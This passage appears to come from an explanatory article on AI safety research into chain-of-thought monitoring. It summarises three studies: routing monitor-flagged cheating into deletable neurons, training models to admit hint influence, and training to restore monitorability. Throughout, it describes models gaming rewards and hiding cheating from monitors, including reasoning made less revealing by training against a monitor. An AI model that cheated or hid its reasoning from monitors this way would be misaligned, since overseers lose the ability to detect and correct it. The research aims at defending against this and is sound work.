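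A designer can also use a monitor without turning its flags into penalties. Ward and colleagues added two sets of artificial neurons to their model. Whenever the monitor flagged an attempt, training changed only the second set, which the researchers deleted at the end. The model gained nothing by hiding from the monitor, because a flag never lowered its reward. On the arithmetic puzzles, every kind of cheating fell to nearly zero, including the kinds the monitor couldn't recognise. The method sometimes lowers performance on the task, and it fails if what the second set learns from detected cheating doesn't extend to the undetected kind.

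Another approach is to make misconduct easier to detect, which raises d. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues taught models to admit when a hint in the prompt had influenced their answer. They then trained the models with rewards that favoured wrong answers suggested by hints. Undetected cheating made up 6% of responses, compared with 88% in models that had not learned to admit it and 99% in models given earlier training meant to make them less susceptible to hints. The models that admitted cheating still cheated, so a designer would need a further step to stop them.

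Training can also restore a model's openness after it has been lost. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning is informative about its final answer. They chose three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, one of them through training against a monitor, and the method made the reasoning of all three easier to monitor. The new training uses no monitor, so the model gains nothing by learning to evade one.
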